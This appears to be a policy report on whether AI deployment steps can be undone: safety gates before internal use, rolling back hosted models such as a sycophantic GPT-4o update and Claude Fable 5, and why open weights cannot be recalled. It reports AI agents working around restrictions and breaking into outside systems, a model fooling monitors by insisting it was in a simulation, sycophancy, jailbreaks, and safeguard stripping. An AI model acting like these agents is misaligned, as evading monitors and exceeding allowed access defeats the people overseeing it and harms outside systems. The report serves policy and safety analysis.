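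OpenAI's experience with the long-horizon model supports the opposing view, that internal use is where faults can be found with the least harm. The company's existing tests had missed the model's tendency to work around restrictions, which staff discovered during limited, monitored use. They paused the model, turned its failures into new tests and built a monitor that evaluates a whole task rather than one action at a time. When they replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The model would have passed a gate that required clean results on the old tests before internal use, and without internal use, customers might have discovered the problem instead.

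Anthropic's audits before release did not show that Mythos 5 would behave as badly as it did, partly because nobody had tested the model on an exercise that looked part real and part simulated and had no legitimate solution. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University argues that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, so developers also need to be able to detect trouble and intervene.

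This argument is convincing against demanding proof of good behaviour before internal use, but much less so against having a gate, because it depends on somebody watching and on the developer suffering the harm from any faults. OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on July 20, the day its staff found evidence linking their agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Internal use had exposed a fault in that case too, but only after agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' coding work and monitored research tests less closely.

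A safety gate should depend on whether the developer can contain the model and quickly notice when containment fails. Anthropic now asks for roughly this from outside testers who run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It asks them to confirm before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, check that the task is solvable, and tell the model what is off limits. It also asks them to run a live monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes outside its scope. Confirming that the environment was sealed would probably have been enough to prevent all four of Anthropic's incidents, which began with an internet connection that nobody knew was open.

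The developer should also have to show that its monitors work, preferably on recordings of past failures. When Anthropic did this, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. These tests used incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so the monitors may do worse on new ones.

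The gate's placement matters as much as its requirements. OpenAI's definition of internal deployment begins after sandbox testing. A gate at that point would have come too late for the Hugging Face intrusion and all of Anthropic's incidents, which happened during tests. Developers should have to pass the gate before they first give a model tools it could use to affect outside systems, and so should partners who test the model elsewhere.

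A developer should also have to pass the safety gate again before greatly increasing the number of agents. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found the message board and began working together. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that testing each agent alone can't always predict how a group will behave, and that group failures may be harder to detect or stop. A developer could start with a few dozen agents, review what they do, and add more only when its monitoring has kept up.

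## How quickly and completely can a hosted model be rolled back?

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights but loses control over what people do with the answers. It can still withdraw the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each done in a case with a well-documented timeline. Withdrawal is the most drastic correction available, and a smaller one is often enough.

### Corrections short of a shutdown

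*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models already on the market. It sorts a provider's options into five groups, from limits on particular users to a shutdown. It leaves out open-weight models because nobody could enforce most of these restrictions on downloaded copies. The right-hand column of the table lists what a provider needs to have ready for each group.

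| Correction | Examples | What the provider needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Ban particular accounts, or cut off everyone outside an approved list | Knowledge of who the users are, and the list itself |
| Limits on volume | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Metering that catches people who open extra accounts |
| Limits on features | Filter outputs, or stop customers from training the model further | A filter that works, and separate switches for separate features |
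| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or block web browsing and other tools | Terms that allow it, and checks on what customers are building |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power, or delete the model | A fallback for customers, and contracts that permit sudden withdrawal |

Limits on users work well when the provider knows its customers. In spring 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to an advanced model available only to selected organisations. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports, citing a source close to Anthropic, that Anthropic did so quickly. Members of the general public are harder to identify. Paying subscribers have given the provider a name and card number, but the provider may not know who is using its model through another company's app unless that company shares its records.

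Providers can also combine corrections. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might keep access open for an approved list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous model until it had fixed the problem. To do that quickly, the developer has to draw up the list beforehand. Customers that can't tolerate an interruption also need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The framework calls for contracts to require such plans and to protect the developer when it restricts a model.

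Cutting off a user achieves little once they have read instructions for a new pathogen, so filters like the classifier Anthropic built to block escape attempts have to act without waiting for a person.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT app. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

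Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, which reduced much of the problem without changing the weights. On Monday they began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

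Before launching the update, OpenAI had tested it on prepared questions. The results of these offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company then gave the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the user data were positive.

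That small trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial's measures included the same ratings. A sycophantic model should score well on them, so a longer trial with the same measures might well have passed it too. OpenAI also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial caused the problem in combination. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

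### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which a small group of trusted partners could use for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards so that Anthropic could offer it to the public. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt the model that got around its safeguards (a jailbreak). Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic and that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with White House officials and the Treasury Secretary on Thursday, June 11.

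On Friday at 1 pm Eastern time, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The deadline passed with the models still online. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a formal export control order arrived at 5:21 pm. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the log of a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The model answered at 9:58 pm, but the script got an error message at 9:59 pm. Anthropic had therefore ended access, at least for him, within 4 hours and 38 minutes of receiving the order.

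The order from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any "foreign person", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could therefore be sure of complying only by shutting off both models for everyone, although the order did not require a global shutdown.

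The government had ordered Anthropic to limit who could use the models, but Anthropic had no identity checks, so it shut them down. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a developer cut off only the users an order covers, but hundreds of millions of people would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

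Anthropic and the government disagree about whether Fable 5 had a serious fault. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic says that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had a lot to lose, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained.

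Officials described a larger danger. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports the government's claim that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. *How a warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. None of these statements includes a test result to compare with Anthropic's, so Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what the jailbreak enabled.

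Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, in effect an approved list. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks of shutdown. The lasting correction was a limit on one feature, enforced by a new classifier that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

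### Where the time went

| | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | About three days from the start of the rollout, by OpenAI's staff | Two days or less from launch, by Amazon's researchers |
| Time to decide | Same day for the system prompt, next day for the rollback | About a day from Amazon's call to the White House until the order |
| Time to act | About 24 hours for the full rollback | 4 hours 38 minutes |
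| Launch to end of access | About five days | Between three and four days |

Anthropic acted faster partly because it left some of the work to its customers. Willison's script received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, and a program that requested Fable 5 by name would have failed until somebody changed it. OpenAI replaced the new version of GPT-4o with the old one, so ChatGPT users didn't have to do anything.

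As in most of the internal incidents, a faster rollback would have helped only a little. If OpenAI had finished the rollback in one hour instead of 24, the faulty update would still have been in use for about four days.

Both problems were found much sooner than the 2026 incidents inside OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which went unnoticed for months. A public launch exposes a model to a huge number of people, some of whom complain or look for vulnerabilities. But almost any user can notice sycophancy, and Amazon's researchers reported what they found. A criminal with a working jailbreak would keep it secret, so two or three days is not a reliable estimate of the normal detection time for a hosted model.

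### What people have already taken from the model

A rollback cannot undo what people have already done because of the model's answers. If ChatGPT egged someone on to send a furious email on the Saturday, rolling back the update by the Tuesday did not unsend it. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its account contains no estimate of how much harm the update did.

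Records can at least help a provider find out who received what. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study and respond to jailbreaks. It could use those records to look for earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak and warn possible victims, but it couldn't take back what an attacker had already learned about a vulnerability.

A hosted model's answers can also become part of another model through distillation, since anyone with an account can get them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that some interfaces also return the model's reasoning or the probabilities it gave to each word, which, from a provider's point of view, gives away even more of the provider's work.

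Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly gained access through resellers that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own interface and other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Banning users and capping their volume, the two mildest corrections in the framework, do little against an operation like this.

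In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. It claimed that accounts run by Alibaba's AI team had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). OpenAI has made similar allegations about DeepSeek (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). These accusations come from competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on chips, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

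If the accusations are even roughly right, distillers can collect many of a model's answers before it is rolled back. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, a distiller could have collected around two million exchanges in the roughly three days Fable 5 was available, more than ten times the total Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. This calculation illustrates the pace and is not evidence that anyone did it. Two million answers would not reproduce the whole model, and Anthropic says large-scale extraction also requires advanced chips.

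Defences against distillation work before or after the leak, but can't reverse it. Fable 5 came with a hidden mechanism that worsened its answers to requests that seemed meant for distillation. Anthropic apologised for not disclosing it, according to Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* (2026). *DistillGuard* (2026) describes watermarks, statistical patterns in a model's outputs that can later reveal that another model learned from them. A watermark might help Anthropic prove where a rival's model got its abilities, but the rival would still be running the model. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

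### Users who want the model back

O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more customers built on them. Their examples of easy withdrawals were two models that hardly anyone had come to rely on: Tay, a chatbot that turned toxic and that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours, and Galactica, a model that made things up and that Meta withdrew after three days.

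Fable 5 was available for about as long as Galactica, and its suspension caused an international row. A British member of parliament said UK hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it, Nolan reports, and a former French prime minister compared AI to electricity and the internet. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Much of the anger was about a foreign government being able to cut off a service overnight, so three days of dependence can't explain all of it. But businesses now adopt a new model almost as soon as it appears, so a provider can no longer assume that an early withdrawal will be painless.

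OpenAI had already learned that users' dependence on a withdrawn model can lead a company to restore it. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression (quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). Other customers cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back and admitted that removing older models so abruptly had been a mistake (*GPT-4o is back in ChatGPT*).

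OpenAI had been replacing an old product, and the version it restored was not the faulty April update, so it could meet users' demands without reintroducing a known danger. A company that had withdrawn a model for helping people build weapons would presumably resist such demands for much longer. Rollback is harder when users enjoy the fault. The Reddit poster missed GPT-4o's warmth, and in April OpenAI had found that a model trained to please people could harm them. If such a model stayed in use for months, the people most affected might be the ones campaigning to keep it.

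Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Such notice is considerate when a model is retired in the ordinary way, but a provider can't give it in an emergency. A provider that makes this promise should explicitly exempt safety withdrawals, or customers will have reason to feel cheated when one happens.

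### What a provider needs before it can roll back

A rollback needs an earlier version that doesn't have the fault. OpenAI had one in April 2025, because the sycophancy came with the update. The Fable 5 case is less clear. Anthropic sent customers to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If that ability was dangerous, the rollback didn't remove it, and if it wasn't, there was little reason to withdraw Fable 5 over this jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't tell whether going back will help should withdraw earlier versions too. The further back the developer has to go, the worse the fallback becomes and the harder customers will press for the faulty model's return. The provider also has to keep the old version ready to run, with enough computers to serve everyone at once.

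The provider must also be able to stop the model on machines it doesn't operate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud services. When Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1, Anthropic said only that it would restore access on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". Willison's log covers Anthropic's own interface, so we can't tell from it when the last cloud customer lost access in June. The 2023 framework advises particular care when a partner has access to the weights, and recommends that partners adopt the same shutdown procedures. A developer could test how quickly it can stop a model everywhere by withdrawing a minor one from every platform at once and timing the slowest.

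Finally, somebody needs the authority to act. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the GPT-4o update was off, but they couldn't stop the launch. In June 2026, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily before ordering it to, using export powers whose scope lawyers dispute. O'Brien and colleagues want every developer to write down who can order which correction. They mention as one model the Andon cord, which any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop production. Amazon similarly lets its customer support agents pull a product from sale after reports of defects. Giving many people this power speeds up decisions but produces more false alarms, so it suits mild corrections, such as a temporary cap on volume, better than a full shutdown.

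An agreed scale of severity would help too. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then requires and how easily others could find the technique. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. The company would presumably have given the June jailbreak a low score, but officials thought it justified an export ban. The scale will therefore settle such disputes only if the two sides also agree on who does the scoring.

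## Why can published weights not be recalled?

People who have downloaded a model's weights can run it on machines they choose, so the developer cannot shut it off. To undo an open-weight release, the developer would have to find every copy and get its holder to delete it. Meta and Microsoft have both tried to withdraw weights that had got out, and neither succeeded. By contrast, when Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5, its customers lost the model because they had used it only on machines run by others.

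### How copies spread

Copying a file of weights produces an exact duplicate, so every copy works as well as the original. Developers usually publish weights on a platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them and upload them to another site, creating a mirror. People can also share the file over BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it, so there is no central server to shut down. Others keep a private copy on a disk. Hugging Face can count how often a model is downloaded from its site, but not how many copies people make afterwards.

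A carmaker can recall faulty cars because it has records of who bought them and because people with bad brakes want them fixed. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records. Someone who downloaded the model to write malware also has no wish to give it up, so a recall would be least likely to recover the most worrying copies.

The developer also cannot switch off a copy remotely. Weights are only numbers, and users load them into software they choose, on computers that need not be online. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* contrasts this with ChatGPT and Claude, where users send their prompts to the company's servers. Running a model on its own servers also helps a company detect misuse. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that might support work on biological weapons. It banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its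 safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would probably never have known.

A developer can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy for all its users in one night by changing the system prompt. The Chinese company Moonshot AI can't do that for people who have downloaded Kimi K3, a model whose weights it published in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and recommends adding stricter instructions to the system prompt. Moonshot can add them on its own service, but anyone else who runs the model has to read the warning and add them.

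Developers also cannot fix copies that were downloaded before outsiders found a fault. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back, according to CBS News. Even a quick fix would have protected only Moonshot's own service and later downloads.

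People also change the models they download. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that developers have built 113,000 variations on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each variation is a different file, so a search for exact copies of the original would miss it. Alibaba has since stopped publishing the weights of its most capable new models, but the older models and their variations remain in circulation.

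### Llama, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its new Llama models to researchers who applied for access. It approved applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The DeepLearning.AI article *Runaway LLaMA* reports that users promptly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. According to Vice, one GitHub repository went offline after Meta named it in a request that accused a user of copyright infringement. But BitTorrent has no central operator that could act on such a request, so the model stayed easy to download there.

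Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. They apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a gate Microsoft required before release, and said they were quickly completing it, Android Authority reports. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was harmful. If Microsoft had hosted the model without releasing its weights, the team could have taken it offline, run the test and put it back if it passed. Because other people already had copies, a bad result would have come too late to be much use.

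Microsoft had a similar experience the following year with VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. It published the model on August 25, 2025, and removed the code from GitHub eleven days later because people had used the tool in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft didn't specify the misuse in the notice, but its list of risks includes impersonation and fraud.

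Microsoft also took down the larger version of the model. That version is still available on Hugging Face in a collection called *vibevoice-models*, whose maintainer got it from another volunteer's copy. The maintainer argues that Microsoft's original MIT licence still covers the weights. The licence has no provision for withdrawing permission.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster than OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update, but OpenAI's withdrawal achieved more because nobody could use the faulty version afterwards. Even if a developer deletes its own copy of published weights, the model remains available until everyone else deletes theirs, which in practice never happens.

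Llama and WizardLM-2 were weak by the standards of 2026, so the failure to recall them probably did little harm. VibeVoice is more troubling, because a fraudster can use a convincing fake voice even if better ones exist.

### How quickly the safeguards come off

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals but can leave out the filters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further or by prompting it cleverly.

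In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested how well AI models' refusals hold up. The newspaper used a free tool from GitHub to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The altered model answered a question about the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas in a crowded room, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

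These tests show that the refusals were gone, but they don't measure how much the answers would help an attacker. The toxicity of ricin is in reference books, and a model can give a confident but wrong answer about chlorine gas. The speed at which the refusals were removed is more worrying than the answers, because there is no obvious reason why a more capable model's refusals would be much harder to remove.

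The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the number of people is smaller than the number of downloads, since one person may download dozens of models and automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. But if even one download in a hundred represents a separate person, 130,000 people have downloaded the models, far more than any developer could trace. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so a withdrawal as fast as WizardLM-2's would have come too late to prevent it.

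Google told the newspaper that this was a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its models rigorously before launch. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, as OpenAI did with its open-weight GPT-OSS models by removing dangerous material from their training data. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago warned that such a model might lack the knowledge to recognise malicious use, and doubted that removing the material would make it behave well.

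Leaving material out of the training data still seems more promising than training a model to refuse to discuss it, at least for information that is hard to find elsewhere, because removing the refusals can't reveal what the model never learned. Someone who has the missing material could train the model on it, but would need the model less. Researchers are also trying to make weights that resist tampering. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes work on model safeguards as largely a cat-and-mouse game. Developers who publish weights are at a disadvantage because attackers can keep working on an old copy that never receives the latest defence. Developers should therefore test a model with its refusals removed before publishing its weights.

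### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights of a closed model, the theft is in effect an open-weight release that the developer didn't choose and that didn't pass a gate. The Llama leak was close to this. Meta had decided to share the weights with a limited group, but within about a week anyone could get them.

Theft also bypasses the safeguards that a developer keeps outside the model. Anyone who had stolen Fable 5's weights could have run them without Anthropic's filters, and the June shutdown would not have disabled the stolen copy.

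Stolen weights may not spread as widely as published ones. A spy agency that worked hard to steal a model would be unlikely to release it publicly. But a secret theft is harder to detect, so the developer may go on believing that it can still withdraw the model from everyone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the protection of weights as a form of nonproliferation, meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also calls for governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium. Weights are harder to track than chips or uranium, because an inspector who counts chips can notice that some are missing, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.

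The reversibility of every earlier step therefore depends partly on security. A developer that claims it can delete a model after training, revoke internal access or roll back a hosted service is assuming that nobody has taken a copy, and it should have to defend that assumption at each gate. OpenAI's July incident gives some reason to doubt it, since agents got into the company's store of passwords and keys, and the same access would have helped a human thief steal a model.

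### What control is left

Developers, platforms and governments can't recall published weights, but they can make them harder to find or use. Each method affects only some people.

| Method | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | People who look only in the obvious places | Anyone who has a copy or can find a mirror |
| Licence terms | Companies that could face a lawsuit | Criminals, anonymous users and often firms that use the model internally |
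| Export controls and sanctions | Large platforms, cloud companies and chip sellers | People beyond the government's reach who already have the weights |
| Hardware needs | People who can't afford to buy or rent enough chips | Well-funded groups, and more people as costs fall |

Hosting sites could do more. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. But in July it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. Many users of these models may just be tired of needless refusals. Removing the most dangerous ones would still be worthwhile, because ready-made versions spare people with little technical skill from having to alter a model themselves. It would do little to stop someone willing to spend ten minutes with the tool.

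Licences mostly protect the developer's business. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells access to the model to get a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. It also requires very large products to display the model's name. Both rules exempt internal use. The licence requires users to obey the law, but it has no clause that lets Moonshot order them to delete the weights.

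A developer could add a recall clause to its next licence, which would be useful for ordinary faults. If a model turned out to give dangerous medical advice, hospitals using it would want to know, and most would probably stop. But the clause would do nothing about deliberate misuse, since someone planning a poisoning is unlikely to worry about breach of contract.

Governments have more power than developers, but they face the same problem with copies already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The June order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic ran the service and could turn it off. If the government sent Meta an identical order about Llama 3.3, Meta could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep running.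 An earlier US rule, from January 2025 and no longer in force, controlled exports of certain closed weights but excluded published ones, as the LessWrong post *The open-weight paradox* explains.

Platforms are an easier target because they have offices and bank accounts. Lawfare reports that the US debate over Chinese open-weight models now includes liability for companies that host them, and that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. Liability or sanctions could keep a model off the main American platforms, and so away from most casual users in the US, but a platform in another country could still offer it.

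The last barrier is hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, to run it efficiently, but it can run on far fewer. On the day the weights came out, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a popular free program for running models, gave instructions for using eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. AMD also validated the model on a single machine with eight of its own chips.

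People don't have to own the chips either. The day after the release, Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power, ran Kimi K3 on 32 older Nvidia H100s for $64 an hour. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. At $64 an hour, a full day would cost $1,536, which would deter a casual user but not an organised criminal group. This was a single run, by a company with a commercial interest in renting out chips.

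The barrier is also getting lower. The eight-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, usually runs on eight H100s. Kimi K3 has almost seven times as many weights and also fits on eight chips, because newer chips have more memory and Moonshot stores most of the weights in a compact four-bit format. The new chips are expensive, but rental prices tend to fall as later generations arrive. Governments can restrict chip sales and require cloud companies to check their customers, and Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals for tracking chips would help them do so. These measures could slow down a group that wants thousands of chips, but a group renting 32 for an afternoon is much harder to spot.

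For some users, it is an advantage that published weights can't be recalled. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 overnight because of a dispute in Washington might also prefer a model that nobody can withdraw. A developer can't offer that assurance and still be able to recall the model.

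### Does a model become harmless with age?

Hardly anyone would choose the original Llama today, because newer models are better and often easier to run. Obsolescence might therefore act as a slow recall, since people gradually stop using an old model and defenders with newer ones can fix the weaknesses it might exploit. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues similarly about AI takeover that if companies got their closed models under control, their lead of roughly six months over open ones would give everyone time to prepare. The essay presents people misusing the models as the greater concern.

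Obsolescence helps most when a defence can make the old capability useless. A model that finds a flaw in a program poses no threat to a computer where that flaw is already fixed. But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that a team led by the researcher Nicholas Carlini had more than 500 potentially exploitable crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, waiting for review. A person has to confirm that each one is real, and then the kernel's security team has to assess it, produce a fix and guide that fix through the rest of the process. The owners of the affected machines then have to install it. Until they do, an attacker with an old model may need only one unfixed flaw.

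The problem is worse in biology, because human bodies can't be updated like software. If a model can give working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, those instructions remain just as useful to an attacker after a better model appears. Vaccines, treatments or controls on materials could make them less dangerous, but these can take years to develop and put in place. Fake voices are somewhere in between, since banks can stop using voices to identify customers, but a grandparent may still trust a familiar voice on the phone.

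An old model also becomes cheaper to run. Running Kimi K3 today usually takes a rack of expensive chips or the money to rent one. Newer models are already available, so fewer people will want it in five years, but far more will be able to afford it. If it has a dangerous ability and there is still no good defence against it, the number of people who could misuse it may keep rising long after most users have stopped using it.

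## Why would a step that cannot be undone need a stricter gate?

A developer that waits six months before publishing a model's weights can still publish them afterwards, perhaps knowing more about what the model can do. Publishing today gives up that choice, because the developer can't take the weights back, whatever it learns in those six months. Economists worked out how to value the lost choice in the 1970s, while debating whether to build on wild land.

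### Beating zero and beating waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate 1974 paper, asked how a planner should decide about irreversible development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. The planner doesn't yet know whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but will find out before the second period. Building now rules out preservation even if it turns out to be the better use, so waiting lets the planner choose with that knowledge.

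Analysts often take a shortcut here, which Fisher admits to having taken himself. They replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare the totals. This undervalues waiting, and the amount by which it does so is the option value:

option value = E[max(built, preserved)] − max(E[built], E[preserved])

"Built" and "preserved" are the land's second-period benefits under each use, and E is the expected value, the average over the possibilities. In the first term the planner chooses after learning the answer, while in the second the planner chooses using only the averages. The first term is never smaller, because the planner can ignore what they learn. If the planner learns nothing, the two terms are equal and the option value is zero.

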